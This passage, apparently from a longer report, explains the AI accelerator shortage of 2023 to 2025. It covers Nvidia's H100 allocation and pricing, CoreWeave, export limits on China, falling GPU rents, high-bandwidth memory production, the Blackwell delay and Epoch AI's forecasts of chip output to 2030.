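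By August, Azure and Google Cloud were effectively full for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon was nearly full. A start-up that ordered 5,000 GPUs through a cloud provider might get 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. Making and installing an H100 takes at least that long, so the shortage hardly delayed buyers whose orders were accepted. The difficulty was getting an order accepted, which depended on Nvidia's choice of customers. Quoted delivery times soon began to fall, but they leave out the companies that the clouds had turned away.

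Waits also differed between servers that used the same chip. Pascal found that lead times were "terrible" for servers with eight H100s but good for those with four. Packaging alone can't explain this, because a packaged H100 can go into either. Most buyers who trained large models wanted eight-GPU servers, so Nvidia may have set aside more chips for four-GPU servers than customers asked for. Or the larger servers may have lacked some other part, which would fit Boyle's remark about components on the board.

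## How Nvidia divided the supply

In 2023, cloud companies could not order as many H100s as they could pay for. Nvidia decided how many each customer got, and it has not published its rules. The fullest description of the process is Clay Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, which relies on unnamed cloud executives and AI founders.

By their account, Nvidia gave each cloud company a quota, but a cloud could get extra chips by lining up a customer that Nvidia liked. If Microsoft's Azure asked for 10,000 H100s for its general cloud business, they came out of its quota, but if it asked for 10,000 for the sole use of Inflection, in which Nvidia had invested, Nvidia might supply them on top of the quota. Nvidia therefore wanted to know who would use the chips, and it preferred well-known brands and start-ups with strong pedigrees. It also gave larger allocations to customers that committed to bigger deals,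 paid more up front and looked like low risks.

Huang has confirmed parts of this in public. On a February 2024 call with investors (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*), he said that cloud companies knew their allocations ahead of time and that Nvidia could get "a twofer" by allocating chips to a cloud company and bringing it the customer at the same time. He did not say whether those chips came on top of a quota. The claim that paying up front earned a larger share still rests on Pascal's unnamed sources.

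On the same call, an analyst asked how Nvidia chose among customers that compete with each other, and Huang answered that Nvidia allocates chips "fairly." He did not define the word, beyond saying that Nvidia tried not to send chips to data centers that weren't ready for them. He had a reason to sound even-handed. Robison (2024) pointed out in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* that customers who suspected favoritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD.

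Huang was more specific in 2026, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia fills orders first come, first served. He said Nvidia works out forecasts with customers before they order. He confirmed having dinner with Elon Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison but denied a story that they had begged him for GPUs there, saying they "just had to place an order."

The two accounts conflict, because a strict first-in, first-out queue would not give favored customers extra chips. Nvidia may have changed its rules between 2023 and 2026. It may also have favored some customers when agreeing on forecasts, then filled the resulting orders in sequence.

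### CoreWeave and the big clouds

The best-known winner was CoreWeave, a small cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs and counts Nvidia among its investors. It was the first cloud to offer H100s. Azure announced a preview on March 13, 2023. Oracle, Lambda and Amazon followed on March 21, and Google on May 10. Pascal wrote that CoreWeave had more H100s than Google Cloud, though he was counting bookings rather than machines in operation.

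Pascal's figure of 35,000 to 40,000 H100s is close to the growth in CoreWeave's GPU count that its later disclosures show. According to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, the company had more than 17,000 GPUs of all types at the end of 2022, 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. It therefore added about 36,000 in 2023. That was a very large number for a company whose 2022 revenue, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, was $16 million. But it was only 2 to 4 percent of Nvidia's output, if Nvidia's accelerator sales that year were equivalent to between 950,000 and 2 million H100s. Omdia estimates that Meta received four times as many GPUs in a single quarter as CoreWeave added that year.

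The Information reported that Nvidia was diverting chips from Amazon and the other big cloud providers because they were developing their own AI chips. Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) made a similar claim but took it from The Information, so it adds no independent support. Pascal had heard the same thing and called it speculation.

CoreWeave's head start may have had other causes. It used InfiniBand, a networking technology sold by Nvidia that most start-ups training large models wanted and that Amazon and Google had been slower to adopt. CoreWeave also said it could put new chips into service as little as two weeks after server makers delivered them, which would help under a rule that favors data centers that are ready. Microsoft was designing its own AI chip too, yet Azure was the second cloud to announce H100s.

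Large cloud providers still accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. Nvidia probably did favor small clouds, but this redirected only a modest share of the chips.

Huang rejected Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Nvidia was splitting up the cloud market, but he said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. By support he seems to have meant investment more than early access to chips. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel is more suspicious of Nvidia's motives, and argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang is funding small clouds to create a "multipolar world." Whatever the motive, Nvidia's money lets a small cloud place orders it otherwise couldn't afford.

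CoreWeave's position was also less secure than it looked. It bought through individual purchase orders and warned investors that it had no long-term contracts guaranteeing supply and that suppliers could raise prices at short notice. It could not easily switch to another chip supplier because its customers' contracts required Nvidia GPUs.

One of those customers was Microsoft, which accounted for 35 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62 percent (about $1.2 billion) in 2024. Microsoft was renting GPUs from a small competitor because its own supply wasn't enough. The rental market partly undid Nvidia's allocation, because it let Microsoft use chips that Nvidia had sold to CoreWeave.

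Start-ups depended on such intermediaries even more, because they seldom bought servers themselves. Cloud companies bought the servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. Start-ups that the biggest clouds turned away tried Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda or FluidStack, which arranges capacity in other firms' data centers. Prices varied widely. One buyer told Pascal that Oracle had quoted close to $4 an hour for an A100, nearly twice Google's quote for the same hardware and length of contract. Few customers would have considered Oracle's price if Google could have supplied all they wanted at its lower price.

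### The antitrust inquiry

Huang acknowledged in September 2024 that allocation strained relations with customers. According to Fortune (2024), customers believed every chip gave its recipient an advantage over rivals who did not get it. By then some complaints had reached the US Justice Department. In August, Fortune (2024) reported allegations that Nvidia had threatened to punish customers who also bought from its competitors. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit."

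In early September, Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Justice Department had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies. Officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*.

Another complaint came from Jim Keller, who runs the rival chipmaker Tenstorrent. He said customers often felt pressure to buy Nvidia's networking gear to secure their access to chips, though he thought the company's tactics were legal. Scott Bickley, an analyst whom Fortune (2024) interviewed, doubted that officials could prove illegal tying, since chipmakers have always sold on allocation schedules that both sides agree to in advance.

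If Nvidia tied the two together, it raised the real price of an H100 without changing the list price. Its accounts show little sign that this happened on a large scale. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, networking revenue was up 217 percent from a year earlier and computing hardware revenue was up 488 percent, so customers were spending less on networking for each dollar of chips. Nvidia could still have pressured particular buyers.

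The Justice Department does not seem to have brought charges over allocation or announced that it had closed the inquiry. The Free Press Journal has since reported on another Justice Department investigation of Nvidia, but it concerns a licensing deal with the chipmaker Groq.

### Why not charge more?

Nvidia was already charging far more than an H100 cost to make. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* cited an estimate by the financial firm Raymond James that the chip and its board components cost $3,320, against a street price of $25,000 to $30,000 for the cheapest version. Those figures imply a gross margin of 87 to 89 percent and a markup of 650 to 800 percent, rather than the headline's 1,000. The estimate may leave out research and development, and some of the street price goes to resellers. Nvidia's overall gross margin was 76 percent.

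A chip can sell for many times what it costs to make and still be priced too low to end the queue for it. One researcher told Pascal that an H100 was up to three times as efficient as an A100 but cost only 1.5 to 2 times as much. By those figures, Nvidia charged less per unit of work for the H100, its scarcest chip, than for the older A100. A cloud executive thought the two offered about the same value for training, but even then most buyers preferred the H100 because it finished sooner.

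Pascal believed that Nvidia was raising prices "to some extent," but Huang denies this. Nvidia's finance chief attributed the higher margin at the end of fiscal 2024 to growing sales of the H100 product family and to cheaper components. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin has also been fairly steady since then. It was 76.7 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2024 and 75 percent two years later, according to South (2026) in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*. South thinks a market-clearing price, which would have eliminated the queue, would almost certainly have been higher than the price Nvidia charged.

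Nvidia also seems to have restrained the price of the B200, the H100's successor. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80 percent, which implies a price of around $32,000. That is close to what an H100 cost in 2023, even though the B200 has 2.4 times as much memory.

Economists have several explanations for why a seller would charge less than buyers are willing to pay. *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) considers customers who must invest before they can buy and can't recover the investment if they get nothing. An AI cloud company is in this position because it has to secure a data center before its chips arrive.

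Suppose a seller has 100 chips a year, and boom years and slumps are equally likely. A large cloud company will pay $40,000 each for all 100 chips in a boom and wants none in a slump. A small cloud company will pay up to $30,000 each for 100 chips in any year, but it needs a data center that costs $300,000 a year whether or not it gets chips. If the seller always charges as much as it can, the large company buys every chip in a boom, and the small one would pay its full $30,000 per chip in a slump. The small company would never recover the cost of its data center, so it doesn't build one. The seller then takes in $4 million in booms and nothing in slumps, or $2 million a year on average.

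Now suppose the seller promises to charge $25,000 a chip every year and to split the chips evenly when both clouds want them. The small cloud gains $5,000 a chip on 50 chips in a boom and 100 in a slump. That averages $375,000 a year, enough to justify the data center. The seller sells out and takes in $2.5 million every year. In this example, the seller would earn more by charging $40,000 in booms and promising a discount in slumps, but the small cloud would then get chips only when nobody else wanted them. The seller would also have to change its prices with demand, which Huang says Nvidia doesn't do.

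The model fits Nvidia fairly well. A customer who expects Nvidia to take all the profit in good years has less reason to build a data center around its chips and more reason to look for an alternative. Selling to small cloud companies also makes Nvidia less dependent on a few giant customers, some of which are trying to replace its products.

*The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* explains the quotas differently. Sellers and buyers form long relationships, and when demand is high, sellers benefit from rationing according to what they know about each buyer. They may put established customers on quotas and turn away new ones. This fits the quotas Pascal described, but not the generous treatment of a newcomer like CoreWeave.

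Raising prices in a shortage also causes resentment. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) found in telephone surveys that people considered it unfair for a company to raise prices just because demand had risen, but acceptable when its profits were under threat. The managers who buy thousands of H100s may care less about fairness than the public does, but they remember how a supplier treated them. Huang gave a similar reason for not selling to the highest bidder, which he called "a bad business practice". He said he preferred to be dependable.

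### Were small buyers simply priced out?

One possible view is that the shortage was mainly a problem of price. On this view, anyone with enough money could get H100s, and the complaints came from small companies that couldn't afford them.

An Nvidia server with eight H100s cost $460,000, including $100,000 for compulsory support, so a start-up that wanted 1,000 H100s needed $57.5 million. Renting reduced the initial cost but usually required a contract of up to three years. Nvidia also preferred low-risk customers who paid up front, which put young companies at a disadvantage even if they could eventually have paid the full price.

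Limited supply, not the list price, kept small companies out. Nvidia's program for start-ups took about $50,000, or 11 percent, off each server, for up to eight servers or 64 GPUs, so a small company could pay less per chip than a large one. But even with tens of millions of dollars to spend, it could not easily get thousands of chips at once, and neither could companies as rich as Microsoft.

Price and credit help explain which buyers went without. They don't explain why somebody had to.

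### Google and China

Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, which it could use for its own models without being subject to Nvidia's quotas. It still needed Nvidia's chips for cloud customers who wanted them, and in August 2023 it was struggling to get H100s.

But TPUs need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging too, so instead of waiting for Nvidia, Google had to wait for TSMC and the memory makers, whose largest customer was Nvidia. In its later estimate of the B200's cost, Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia held 63 to 70 percent of CoWoS capacity, leaving the rest for Google, AMD, Amazon and others. While TSMC's packaging lines were full, each wafer it packaged for Google meant one fewer for Nvidia, so more TPUs added much more to Google's computing than to the world's total.

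Designing a custom chip may also save less money than one would expect from Nvidia's margins. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that the firms that help develop custom chips earn margins of about 65 percent, against about 70 percent for Nvidia. If both numbers are right, a custom chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for about $2,860, which is 14 percent less than the $3,330 or so for an Nvidia chip with the same cost. Huang has an obvious interest in making the alternative look expensive. A second source of scarce chips was still valuable to Google, even without a large saving.

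The Chinese companies ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent wanted large numbers of H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China, and had the money to buy them. Late in 2023, US licensing rules cut off much of that trade. Nvidia reported that its data center sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter that ended in January 2024.

The loss of so many Chinese orders was an unplanned test of whether demand elsewhere could absorb the supply. If other buyers had had no money left to spend, Nvidia should have been left with unsold chips. Instead, its data center revenue rose 27 percent from the previous quarter, and inventory stayed low. The test isn't perfect, because budgets outside China were growing too, but the result is hard to explain if buyers were short of money.

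US export rules limited what the Chinese companies could buy, so neither a bigger budget nor a new packaging plant in Taiwan would have got them a legal H100. In 2025 Washington also restricted the H20, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for the lost sales, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July the US government said it would license the sales after all, in return for a share of the revenue, but in late August Nvidia still couldn't forecast what it would earn in China. Huang called the Chinese market a "$50 billion opportunity" over the next few years. Counting that money as demand the factories couldn't meet would exaggerate the shortage, because the law blocked much of it.

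### What more money could buy

Outside China, an individual buyer with enough money could usually improve its access to GPUs. It could pay Nvidia up front, get a data center ready sooner, rent from CoreWeave or accept Oracle's higher rates. CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt commitments by the end of 2024, and its stock of GPUs grew almost fivefold that year. An equally well-connected company that could not borrow would have grown far more slowly.

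Every H100 that went to CoreWeave in 2023 came off packaging lines already running at capacity, and another customer would gladly have taken it. More money could have increased total output only by paying for new packaging and memory lines, which would have opened too late for anyone already in the queue.

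## 2024: shorter waits, sold-out memory and a late new chip

The wait for H100s shortened in early 2024, well before TSMC had expected relief. UBS analysts told clients that it had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. An H100 takes about six months to make, so Nvidia must have been filling new orders with chips already in production. By this measure, ordinary buyers no longer faced a shortage.

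Shorter waits also posed a risk to Nvidia. A manufacturer with a backlog can ship old orders as well as new ones, but once the backlog is gone, its sales depend on new orders alone. Nvidia's growth might therefore slow within two or three quarters, much sooner than investors assumed. UBS still raised its earnings forecasts and share price target for the company.

The Information reported that some companies were reselling H100s or cutting their orders because the chips had become easier to get and idle ones were expensive to keep (Tom's Hardware, *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*). Amazon had introduced a service that let customers book GPUs for short periods, which gave them less reason to own any. Buyers had also become choosier about price and wanted smaller clusters (groups of accelerators wired together to work on one job).

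Developers of large language models still had trouble getting the tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs they needed, and some waited months. Nvidia's prices had not fallen. A company with a few hundred surplus H100s could easily sell them, but that many chips would do little to ease OpenAI's continuing shortage.

### Rents fall by a third, or by three quarters

Rental prices are the most precisely dated evidence that the shortage eased. The table shows two series from the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has tracked rental prices since 2023. The composite index averages prices across the cloud market, with extra weight on the hyperscalers. The contract prices are for one-year rentals and cover the middle half of the market.

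| Period | Composite index, per H100 per hour | One-year contract, per H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
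| Oct 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| Dec 2025 | $2.81 | $1.45–2.00 |

Between the second half of 2023 and the end of 2024, the composite index fell by 41 percent and the middle of the contract range by about a third. The contract series is the better guide to what most customers paid. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most GPU rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Posted prices often lag behind contract prices, and customers may not actually pay them. Contract rents reached their low of about $1.70 in October 2025 and rose in 2026.

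The fall looked much steeper to people who rented by the hour. H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, climbed above $8, and by October 2024 had fallen three quarters from that peak to around $2. Cheah wrote that month in *$2 H100s* that the market had flipped from shortage to oversupply. But only desperate start-ups paid $8, and the lowest prices of 2024, between $1 and $2, were for small slices of time sold at auction. Customers who could commit for a year never faced the $8 price, because one-year contracts cost only about $3 an hour in 2023.

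Eugene Cheah knew the GPU market as a buyer, because his company, Featherless.AI, rents GPUs to serve other people's models. In 2023, cloud companies had pushed start-ups into contracts of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, often with half or all of the money due up front. Many of these customers planned to train models from scratch. Then Meta and others released capable models that anyone could download, and it became cheaper to fine-tune one of those. Fine-tuning usually takes one server, or at most four, whereas training even a small model takes 16 or more. Some customers had already paid for hardware that arrived after they had dropped their training plans, so they sublet it for whatever they could get.

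Demand for rented chips also fell among the largest customers. Meta, xAI and, in effect, OpenAI were moving from public clouds to their own clusters, because the clouds' clusters of about a thousand servers had become too small for them. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 or more H100 servers to train a model from scratch, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size. This doesn't prove there was a surplus, since one team might want more chips than all the smaller clusters had together, but it explains how small clusters could go unrented. A hundred clusters of 128 GPUs can't replace one cluster of 12,800, and Cheah expected big clusters to keep renting at a premium, for $2.90 an hour or more.

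Rents also never fell as far as they would in a real glut. Cheah put the cost of buying and installing an H100 at $50,000 or more and calculated that an owner who charged less than $1.65 an hour would lose money over five years. But once the chip is installed, that money is spent, and the owner gains from any rent above the running cost. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 with its supporting equipment draws up to 1,700 watts and that data centers pay about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity costs up to about 15 cents an hour. Staff, space and repairs add to that. If large numbers of H100s had been idle, owners competing for tenants could have charged far less than $1 an hour and still covered their running costs. At the end of 2024, the typical contract was still around $2 an hour.

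Some of the price decline would have happened even if every H100 had been in use. Nvidia announced the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024. When customers expect a new chip to do much more work per dollar, few will sign a long contract for the old one at the old price.

Still, the rental market had slack. SemiAnalysis later recalled that before late 2025, cloud companies had far more GPUs in stock and several would compete for the same customer. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, March 2025) said the market's exuberance had "cooled off," as SemiAnalysis had predicted in December 2023. A start-up that wanted a few dozen H100s in late 2024 was limited by its own budget.

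### Satisfied demand or more supply?

A rough calculation suggests that H100 waits fell because supply grew and demand fell. TSMC's packaging capacity grew by 50 to 90 percent in the second half of 2023. With an unchanged backlog, that growth would have cut a wait of eight to eleven months to between four and seven. UBS found waits of three or four months, so the backlog had probably shrunk too. Part of the drop may have come about because companies, fearing shortages, had earlier ordered more than they needed or ordered early.

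Tom's Hardware suggested that US rules on chip exports to China might also have left Nvidia with more chips to sell elsewhere. It doubted that this could explain so large a fall in waits, though the lost orders must have helped other buyers somewhat.

On Nvidia's February 2024 results call, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri said the total of the company's inventory, purchase commitments and prepaid supply was slightly down. He asked whether Nvidia needed to commit less to suppliers because lead times were shorter, or whether it was close to filling its backlog. According to Insider Monkey's transcript, Kress replied that Nvidia shipped goods to customers as soon as they came in, and that some commitments covered the next two quarters and others several years. She did not say whether the backlog was nearly gone.

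Nvidia's data center revenue kept rising throughout 2024, though it should have leveled off by the summer or autumn if demand had been satisfied. It grew from $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024 to about $22.6 billion in the next, and then to $26.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July, which Nvidia reported as 154 percent more than a year before. It reached $30.8 billion in the autumn and $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

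Higher prices explain little of this growth. Between January and July 2024, data center revenue rose by 43 percent and the cost of everything Nvidia sold rose by about 41 percent. Some of the extra cost came from defective Blackwell parts, but most of it must have been for additional hardware. Unsold chips did not accumulate either. Nvidia held $6.7 billion of inventory at the end of July, less than three months' worth at the rate it was selling. Customers overall were buying more H100s than ever, even though some were trying to get rid of theirs.

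TSMC's statements in 2024 also suggest that supply grew but still fell short of demand. In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), C. C. Wei forecast that revenue from AI processors for servers would more than double that year. By October the company expected it to more than triple, whereas it would have had to cut its forecast if its customers had been running out of money.

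Wei was blunter when TSMC (2024) reported its next results in July. A JPMorgan analyst reminded him that he had expected supply and demand to balance by the end of the year. "I also tried to reach the supply and demand balance, but I cannot today," Wei said. He now hoped for balance in 2025 or 2026. CoWoS capacity was more than doubling in 2024, he planned to at least double it again in 2025, and he was asking outside packaging firms to help. He said packaging was "not enough and in great shortage," which would limit his customers' growth. TSMC doubled its capacity as promised, but the date when Wei expected supply to meet demand moved back by at least a year, which again fits Arrow's model.

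Wei had reason to stress scarcity, since TSMC was trying to charge its customers more. On the same call, he said that the gross margin on advanced packaging, once much lower than the company's average, was now close to it. He credited larger scale and lower costs, though a shortage would also have let TSMC raise prices. But telling investors that TSMC was holding back its best customers was awkward, and the company was preparing to spend its own money on the expansion, which both suggest that the shortage was real.

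There are also signs that budgets were tight. As in 2023, buyers were diverting money from other equipment to AI hardware. In April, Wei said that hyperscalers were moving their spending from traditional servers to AI servers, and he called demand for traditional servers "lukewarm."

The evidence from renters and factories seems to conflict mainly because it concerns different buyers and dates. A rental quote in August 2024 was for a chip already in a data center, whereas an order at TSMC that month was for a chip that would not run until 2025, probably in a large company's own cluster. Small customers could find an H100 easily, but the biggest buyers wanted more new chips than TSMC could package.

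### Why high-bandwidth memory sold out

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was in short supply too, along with packaging. In March 2024 Sanjay Mehrotra, the chief executive of the American memory maker Micron, told investors that the company's HBM was sold out for 2024 and that it had already allocated the overwhelming majority of its 2025 output. In May Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK Hynix, said that his company's HBM was sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025. In August Epoch AI described HBM as nearly sold out until 2026.

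"Sold out" is weaker evidence of a shortage than it sounds, because memory makers usually agree on HBM volumes and prices with a few customers about a year ahead and then make what those customers ordered. They could be sold out in this sense even if nobody wanted more. The statements do show that buyers had committed long in advance, and that a chip designer who wanted more memory in late 2024 would find almost none unclaimed. Stronger evidence is that the memory makers were converting factory space from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which they would be unlikely to have done for orders they could already fill.

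HBM is hard to make quickly because of how manufacturers build the stack. They start with fairly ordinary DRAM wafers, but also etch thousands of narrow holes into each die and fill them with copper to form the stack's vertical wires. They then glue the wafer to a support and grind its back until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimeter thick, exposing the ends of the wires. After cutting the wafer, they stack eight thinned dies on the controller die, line up thousands of tiny solder bumps between each pair, and bond them. SK Hynix melts all the bumps in the stack at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron instead lay a film between the dies and press each one down with heat.

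A single failure can ruin a stack. If each layer goes on successfully with probability q, and a failed layer can't be repaired, a stack of n layers succeeds with probability

stack yield = qⁿ

If each layer has a 98 percent chance of working, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks do. Each failed stack wastes the good dies in it. The manufacturer tests the dies before stacking them, but thinning and bonding can still crack a good die or leave a bump unconnected.

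HBM also uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, because its vertical wires and very wide connection occupy space that an ordinary chip would use to store data. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that an HBM die was 35 to 45 percent larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and generation, and that its yield, including the stacking, was 20 to 30 percent lower. If the second figure means 20 to 30 percent fewer working dies, HBM needs roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times as much wafer area per bit (1.35 ÷ 0.8 to 1.45 ÷ 0.7). Micron said its newest type, HBM3E, used about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits.

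Because of that ratio, converting ordinary memory lines to HBM gives up much more memory than it adds. Suppose a company makes 100 units of DDR5 a year and moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM. At Micron's ratio, it loses 10 units of DDR5 and gains a little over 3 units of HBM. Epoch AI expected HBM volume to double or triple between 2023 and 2024, with much of the growth coming from wafers that would otherwise have made ordinary DRAM. Converting wafers was faster than building a new fab, but it would eventually cause a shortage of ordinary memory if it continued.

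New buildings took longer. In April 2024 SK Hynix announced a new fab in Cheongju, South Korea, called M15X, and planned to finish construction in November 2025, so large-scale production there could not start for 19 months. Even in a finished fab, HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to produce than DDR5, according to TrendForce. A new supplier's HBM also has to pass the chip designer's tests before it can add to the designer's supply. Reuters reported in May 2024 that the latest HBM from Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, had not passed Nvidia's tests because of problems with heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed.

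Each new accelerator also used more memory than the last. The H200, which uses the same logic die as the H100, has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, and Blackwell's B200 has 192. As buyers moved from the H100 to the B200, memory makers could more than double their output of HBM and still supply no more accelerators than before.

### Blackwell arrives late

Blackwell was too big for Nvidia's usual packaging. The B200 joins two logic dies, each about as large as a die can be, and surrounds them with eight stacks of memory. The H100 used CoWoS-S, whose base is a single sheet of silicon, and larger sheets are more fragile and expensive. For Blackwell, TSMC used CoWoS-L, whose base is mostly organic material, with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring has to be densest. The bridges carry signals between the two logic dies and between the dies and their memory.

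Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, thought the switch to CoWoS-L might ease the shortage because it does not need the large silicon interposer that had held back CoWoS-S. When he asked Wei about this on the July call, Wei answered, "Yes and no." Some machines could serve every version of CoWoS, but each version also needed its own tools, so a line set up for the H100 was only partly useful for its successor.

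The change also affected memory. At Epoch AI's allowance of 11 by 11 millimeters for each memory position, an H100's logic die and six memory positions cover roughly 1,540 square millimeters, while two dies of the same size and eight positions cover roughly 2,600. A CoWoS wafer that holds 29 H100 packages would hold about 17 of the larger ones, or fewer, because large rectangles leave more of a round wafer unused.

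| Per CoWoS wafer | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 29 | about 17 |
| Logic dies | 29 | about 34 |
| Memory | 2,320 gigabytes | about 3,260 gigabytes |

The switch to Blackwell cut the number of packages per wafer by about 40 percent, but each wafer carried slightly more logic and about 40 percent more memory. Counting accelerators therefore makes the switch look worse for computing power than it was. Because each wafer carried more memory, the packaging capacity TSMC added for Blackwell also required proportionally more HBM, which was already sold out.

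In May 2024 Huang said that Blackwell shipments would start that quarter and increase in the next, and that customers would have data centers running by the end of the year. Nvidia then found a fault in the chip, and in early August The Information reported a delay of at least three months. Later that month Nvidia was still shipping only samples. It said it had changed one of the masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's circuits, to raise the share of working chips. It also said full production would begin between November and January.

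In October Huang acknowledged a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault. He said the chip worked, but too few of those manufactured were usable. He dismissed reports that the problem had caused a quarrel with TSMC. Nvidia did not describe the flaw in detail, but SemiAnalysis had reported in August that parts of the package expanded by different amounts as they heated up, so the package warped and connections failed. It also reported that Nvidia had to redesign the top layers of metal wiring and the bumps on the logic die. This fits Nvidia's account, since changing the upper wiring would improve yields without altering what the chip does.

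Even a small correction takes months, because TSMC has to make new masks, print new wafers, and package and test the chips before anyone knows whether the fix worked. Wafers that had not yet reached the altered layers could use the new mask, but finished ones were of little use. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and that memory accounts for about half of that, so each faulty package wasted about $3,000 worth of memory, the scarcest component. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4 percent to 75.1 percent in the quarter that ended in July, partly because the company wrote off low-yielding Blackwell material.

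Nvidia's sales kept growing despite the delay because customers kept buying H100s and H200s. Some had little choice if they wanted chips that year. Others could wait for Blackwell, which would have reduced demand for the H100 even if they had money to spend. Falling H100 rents in 2024 may therefore partly reflect buyers waiting for the newer chip.

By October 2024, Nvidia was saying that Blackwell was sold out for the next year, according to the editor's introduction to Cheah's article. That same month, Cheah advised readers not to buy new H100s. Both could be right. Blackwell's output started from almost nothing and depended on new tools, new masks and the latest memory. The H100 came off mature production lines, and new units had to compete in the rental market with those made over the previous two years.

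The change was fast once it began. Blackwell brought in $11 billion for Nvidia from November 2024 to January 2025, its first quarter of volume sales. All other data center revenue fell to about $24.6 billion, a fifth less than in the quarter before. H100 sales were declining, but Nvidia's total data center revenue grew by 16 percent in three months.

### How far chip production might grow by 2030

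In August 2024 Epoch AI used several of these figures to estimate how large a training run could be by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. The computing used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2030 would need a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic). That would be about 10,000 times the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and would require almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips.

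Epoch AI considered this many chips feasible. It named packaging and HBM as the main constraints on production, and said packaging was slow to expand because new plants needed complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff. Wafers seemed unlikely to be the limit, since even 2 million H100s a year would use only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity on the process used to make them.

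For its forecast, Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, that TSMC's leading-edge wafer output would grow by 5 to 20 percent a year, and that about a fifth of those wafers would go to data center GPUs. It also assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's stock of AI chips and use about 80 percent of its share for training. The middle estimate was about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single developer's training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which was more than four times what the trend required.

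The range ran from 20 million to 400 million. Most of that spread could come from the growth rate. Over six years, annual output grows almost 5-fold at 30 percent a year and 64-fold at 100 percent. Nobody in 2024 could say which rate was closer to the truth. Epoch AI's lower figures rested partly on TSMC's April forecast that revenue from AI processors would grow by 50 percent a year for five years. After allowing for rising prices, Epoch AI took this to mean about 35 percent more chips a year. AMD's forecast implied about 60 percent.

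Epoch AI's near-term numbers were soon out of date. It cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026. When an analyst mentioned that rate in July, Wei said it was "out of my mind" and that he was adding capacity wherever and whenever he could. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2024 AI revenue. This suggests that factories could expand faster than their owners had planned a few months earlier, though it doesn't prove that growth would stay so fast until 2030.

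Epoch AI forecast only what would be technically possible and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such growth required. It expected electric power to limit growth before chip production did.

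## 2025: which components were scarce, and whether power was scarcer

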